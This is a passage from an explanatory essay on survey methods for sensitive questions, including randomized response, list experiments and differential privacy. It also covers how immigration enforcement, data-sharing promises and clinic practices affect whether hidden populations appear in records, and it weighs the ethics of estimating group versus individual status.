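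But a yes still raises the probability that a patient is at risk from 20% to 43%, because 150 of the 350 patients who say yes are at risk. Setting p closer to one half would protect people better but add more noise, and at exactly one half the answers would carry no information.

### Tests against known answers

Most studies of such techniques check only whether they produce more admissions than a direct question. In *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues could check whether the answers were true. In 1995 they interviewed people whom Dutch authorities had already caught hiding income from the benefits office. The interviewers didn't know this, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out.

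When interviewers asked directly, 25% of people admitted that they had at some point failed to declare income. Among people who typed their answers into a computer, 19% did. Randomized response produced higher estimates of 43% using dice and 49% using colored cards.

Even with the better version, about half the respondents denied something the authorities had already punished. Some may not have thought of it as fraud. But unemployed people were less willing to admit it than people who no longer received benefits. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest that randomized response largely removed the effect of embarrassment but was less successful against fear of repercussions. The letter announcing the survey came from the benefits office, which probably added to that fear.

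For *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) interviewed 552 people in a German metropolitan area who had been convicted of minor offenses. Randomized response drew no more admissions than direct questions.

Randomized response may fail partly because innocent people dislike giving answers that sound like confessions. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments on this, some of which produced prevalence estimates below zero. Suppose respondents each flip a coin, and those who get heads must say yes whatever the truth, while the rest answer truthfully. If nobody has done the thing in question, 50% should say yes. But if a tenth of those who get heads refuse to say yes, only 45% do, and the estimate is (0.45 − 0.5) / 0.5, or −10%.

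In a variant called the crosswise model, respondents get a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. They report only whether their two answers are the same, so they never have to say yes to the sensitive question. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the method on 1,685 members of a German online panel and included two traits that almost nobody there has. It estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection, while direct questions put both at about zero. A higher estimate is therefore not always more accurate, and a survey using this method could estimate that several percent of a town's residents are undocumented when none are.

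### List experiments

In a list experiment, people report only how many items on a list apply to them, which conceals their answer on the sensitive item. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, tested the method on a 2011 vote in Mississippi, where voters rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. One group of voters heard a list of four activities, such as discussing politics with family or paying union dues, and said how many they had done. Another group heard the same list plus voting yes on the amendment. The groups averaged 1.54 and 2.11 activities, a difference of 0.56 before rounding, so an estimated 56% voted yes and 44% voted no.

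The table compares the methods, using the raw answers of everyone who gave one.

| Method | Estimated "no" vote | Refused or didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | about 2% |
| Randomized response | 63% | 13% |
| Official result in the same counties | 65% | |

This is the most favorable result for randomized response among these tests. But Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties where they expected voters to conceal a "no", and the secret was embarrassing rather than dangerous. Only 5.3% of the voters they tried to reach took part, and that rate differed little between methods, since people decide whether to answer the phone before they hear which method the survey uses. The techniques may improve the answers of people who are already talking to an interviewer, but they do nothing to bring in people who avoid surveys altogether.

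Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that direct questions were usually off by less than ten percentage points. They also argue that respondents misreport only if they have in mind a person or organization that could learn their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. If so, a technique for getting honest answers has to change what respondents believe, and a mathematical proof of privacy may not do that.

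Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, tested a way to protect anonymity that respondents could see. In a survey of 8,385 young Egyptians, respondents wrote on an unsigned sheet whether they planned to migrate to Europe without papers, folded it and mixed it with other people's sheets in a transparent bag. The estimates matched those from a list experiment and were about as precise as those from a direct question, whereas list experiments are typically some 14 times noisier. Nobody knew how many respondents really planned to leave, so the agreement between the two methods is encouraging but doesn't validate either.

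The evidence from immigrants in the United States is discouraging. The 2026 study *Eliciting Legal Status Through Social Media Surveys Among Immigrants* tested three ways to ask 2,027 Mexican and Venezuelan immigrants about their status. It found signs that some people answered direct questions falsely, but its estimates of the undocumented share were far from the available reference figures. Recruiting through Facebook and Instagram may account for some of the difference, and the reference figures are also uncertain.

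### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, turns this kind of protection into a measurable guarantee. An organization adds random noise to its results so that each possible result is nearly as likely without any one person's record as with it:

P(result | data with her) ≤ e^ε × P(result | data without her)

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Warner's spinner provides a version of this guarantee for each answer. With p = 0.75, an at-risk patient is three times as likely to say yes as any other patient, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

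Where the noise is added determines whether the clinic sees true answers, and it greatly affects accuracy. In the central version, the clinic keeps everyone's true answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the local version, which includes the spinner, each patient adds noise to their answer before the clinic hears it. At the same ε, a published count of at-risk patients would typically be off by about one person in the central version, while the spinner alone would put an estimate for 1,000 patients off by about 27.

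Organizations therefore tend to prefer the central version, and the Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. But it doesn't protect people from the collector. If immigration officers can open the clinic's database, noise in the published tables doesn't protect the patients in it. Respondents do seem to care about this. Crépon and colleagues cite a study in Nigeria in which people were less likely to give sensitive answers when analysts could still see the answers.

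The local version protects people from a collector they fear, but it works only for collecting statistics. Nobody can bill Medicaid or deliver insulin using a randomly altered address. Neither version hides facts about groups. A noisy table can still show that one district has many people at risk, and a company can still infer a woman's status from what her friends disclose.

In 2021, Rachel Cummings and colleagues found that people were more willing to share data in hypothetical scenarios when the risk of a leak was lower, but that common descriptions of differential privacy gave them misleading expectations. These findings don't show that differential privacy would persuade a frightened patient to go to a clinic.

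### Promises and barriers

Most protection for people's data is a legal promise. Title 13 of the U.S. Code restricts individual census answers to statistical use, and employees who disclose them face up to five years in prison. Congress weakened an earlier version of that protection during the Second World War. The Census Bureau told the army how many Japanese Americans lived in small areas, which helped the army round them up. In 1943 the bureau also gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

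In 1995 Eleanor Singer and colleagues reviewed the experiments on assurances of confidentiality and found that the assurances slightly improved responses to sensitive questions. An earlier experiment suggested that an elaborate assurance can put people off, perhaps by alerting them to a risk they hadn't considered.

A barrier that no single organization can remove is more convincing than a promise. In the Dutch study, the interview company had the addresses but didn't know who had committed fraud, the researchers received the answers without addresses, and the benefits office knew whom it had caught but didn't see the answers. Yet nobody told the respondents that the researchers would learn about their past fraud, so any who suspected that the researchers knew more than they admitted were right.

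It is harder to establish how much one broken assurance makes people doubt the next. The closest evidence comes from Pakistan, where the public learned in 2011 that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination rates then fell more in districts with stronger support for Islamist parties. The Taliban used the story in its propaganda, so the fall wasn't a response to the breach alone.

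The government's reversal on Medicaid data will probably make patients doubt its next promise, and perhaps promises from hospitals that had no part in the decision, though this is only an expectation. Measuring the effect would require comparing how similar people respond to the same assurance before and after the reversal, and separating distrust from fear of the raids happening at the same time.

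### Not asking

An organization can't hand over data it never recorded, but not asking for it doesn't always reassure people. Dallas County's public clinics don't ask about citizenship, according to The Texas Tribune, but they still gave far fewer vaccines in August 2025 than a year earlier. Patients can't easily tell which agencies share data, and being asked for a name and address may be enough to frighten them.

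CommUnityCare, which runs clinics in Austin, went further by setting up a telehealth service that doesn't require information someone could use to track a patient down. This addresses both the fear of being arrested on the way to a clinic and the fear of being traced through a record, whereas an ordinary video visit addresses only the first. Tara Trower, the organization's deputy chief executive, told the Tribune that it was seeing a record number of patients "again this year". She gave no figures, and the clinics were also rescheduling appointments and correcting rumors about data sharing, which could have helped too. The service may have reached people who would otherwise have avoided care, but we can't tell how many from her account.

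The design has drawbacks for both medical care and data. Like any video visit, it can't include lab work. A clinic that can't trace patients may also be unable to call them back about a worrying symptom, or to tell whether five visits were by one person or five. Its records would cover more of the hidden population but contain less information about each person.

### When enforcement eases

If fear keeps people out of records, reducing the danger should bring some of them back. Jácome (2022) tested this in Dallas in *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting*. In 2015 the federal government replaced Secure Communities with the Priority Enforcement Program, which focused on immigrants convicted of serious crimes. Requests to hold people with felony convictions hardly changed, but those for people with minor convictions or none fell.

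Jácome compared crimes reported by Hispanic residents with those reported by Black and white residents of the same neighborhoods from 2014 to 2016. After the change, reports of violent and property crime by Hispanic residents rose by about 4% relative to reports by the other two groups, or roughly 1,200 more reports over a year and a half. The share of suspects and arrestees who were Hispanic stayed about the same, and neither census surveys nor school enrollment showed a sudden influx of Hispanic residents. Increased reporting therefore explains the rise better than an increase in crime does.

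The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 7%. The increase came from reports of burglary, theft and other financial crimes, with no detectable rise in reports of crimes such as assault. Most Hispanic residents of Dallas had legal status, so a 4% rise across the whole group could reflect a much larger change among those with something to fear. Jácome also cites research showing that immigrants who gained legal status under a 1986 amnesty became more likely to report crimes.

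The program ended in January 2017, but Jácome's method could not show whether the additional reports disappeared along with the reassurance. Reporting by the comparison group seems to have changed that year too, so the method could no longer isolate the effect.

Counts of reported crime can miss such effects. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that Secure Communities made Hispanic victims less likely to call the police and increased offending against them, while the number of reported crimes stayed the same. Police records would therefore have given a model trained on them no sign of the increase. A Cato Institute brief (2024) put the increase in victimization at 16%. If the number of reports by Hispanic victims also stayed the same, their chance of reporting a given crime must have fallen by about 14%.

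The same problem complicates research on sanctuary policies. In 2020 David Hausman found that these policies reduced deportations by about a third and had no detectable effect on recorded crime. That is good evidence against a large crime wave, but it can't show whether reporting improved, because a rise in reporting could have offset a fall in crime. Ricardo Martínez-Schuldt and Daniel Martínez instead used victim survey data from 1980 to 2004 and found that Latinos became more likely to report violent crimes after their areas adopted sanctuary policies. However, areas that chose these policies may also have improved relations with immigrants in other ways at the same time.

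### Whether to find the people who hide

Better estimates can help hidden people. A county that knows how many residents avoid its clinics can send mobile nurses or fund more interpreters. An enforcement agency can use the same estimates to decide where to send officers, and the people concerned have no say in which happens.

One position is that analysts should leave some gaps in the data unfilled. People who keep out of a record have often judged the risk better than an analyst can, and inferring the missing information takes away the protection they chose. They also bear most of the harm if the estimate reaches the wrong agency. But leaving people out also harms neighbors and citizen children who never chose to hide, for example through fewer clinics and less political representation.

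Others hold that enforcement agencies should have the data. Governments pass immigration and benefit laws expecting officials to enforce them, and it seems odd for one department to help people avoid a law that another must apply. Taxpayers also have an interest in knowing what public services cost and who receives them. The Texas governor's office defends its hospital question on those grounds, although that argument supports collecting totals more than identifying patients. Secrecy between agencies can also do serious harm. In 2003, a British inquiry into the murder of eight-year-old Victoria Climbié found that police, hospitals and social services had repeatedly failed to share what they knew.

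The best-supported objection to sharing data with an enforcement agency is that it drives people, including citizens, away from the service that collected the data. The agency then gets worse records, and the service loses patients or witnesses. This objection is stronger against giving an agency routine access to everyone's records than in cases of grave and specific danger, such as Victoria Climbié's, where it doesn't settle what to do. The program in Dallas suggests that governments can keep pursuing serious offenders while giving other people less reason to hide.

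Much of the conflict depends on whether an analyst wants to know the size of a group or the status of a person. Suppose 2,000 of a district's 10,000 residents lack legal status. A model correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else, so it flags 1,600 people who lack status and 800 who don't. If the analyst knows those error rates, the total is easy to recover:

(0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

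The arithmetic is the same as Warner's. The estimate for the district is exactly right, although the model is wrong about 1,200 individuals. A health department can use the 20% estimate to plan its services, but an agency that visited the flagged addresses would be wrong about one in every three people.

The distinction between describing a group and identifying its members weakens as the group gets smaller. An estimate that nine in ten residents of one building lack legal status names no one, but officers can use it to decide which building to visit. The counts that the army received in 1942 didn't name anyone either. An analyst planning services can reduce this danger by reporting figures only for large areas and deleting any scores for individuals. A county deciding how many nurses to hire doesn't need figures for single buildings, so there is little reason to produce them.
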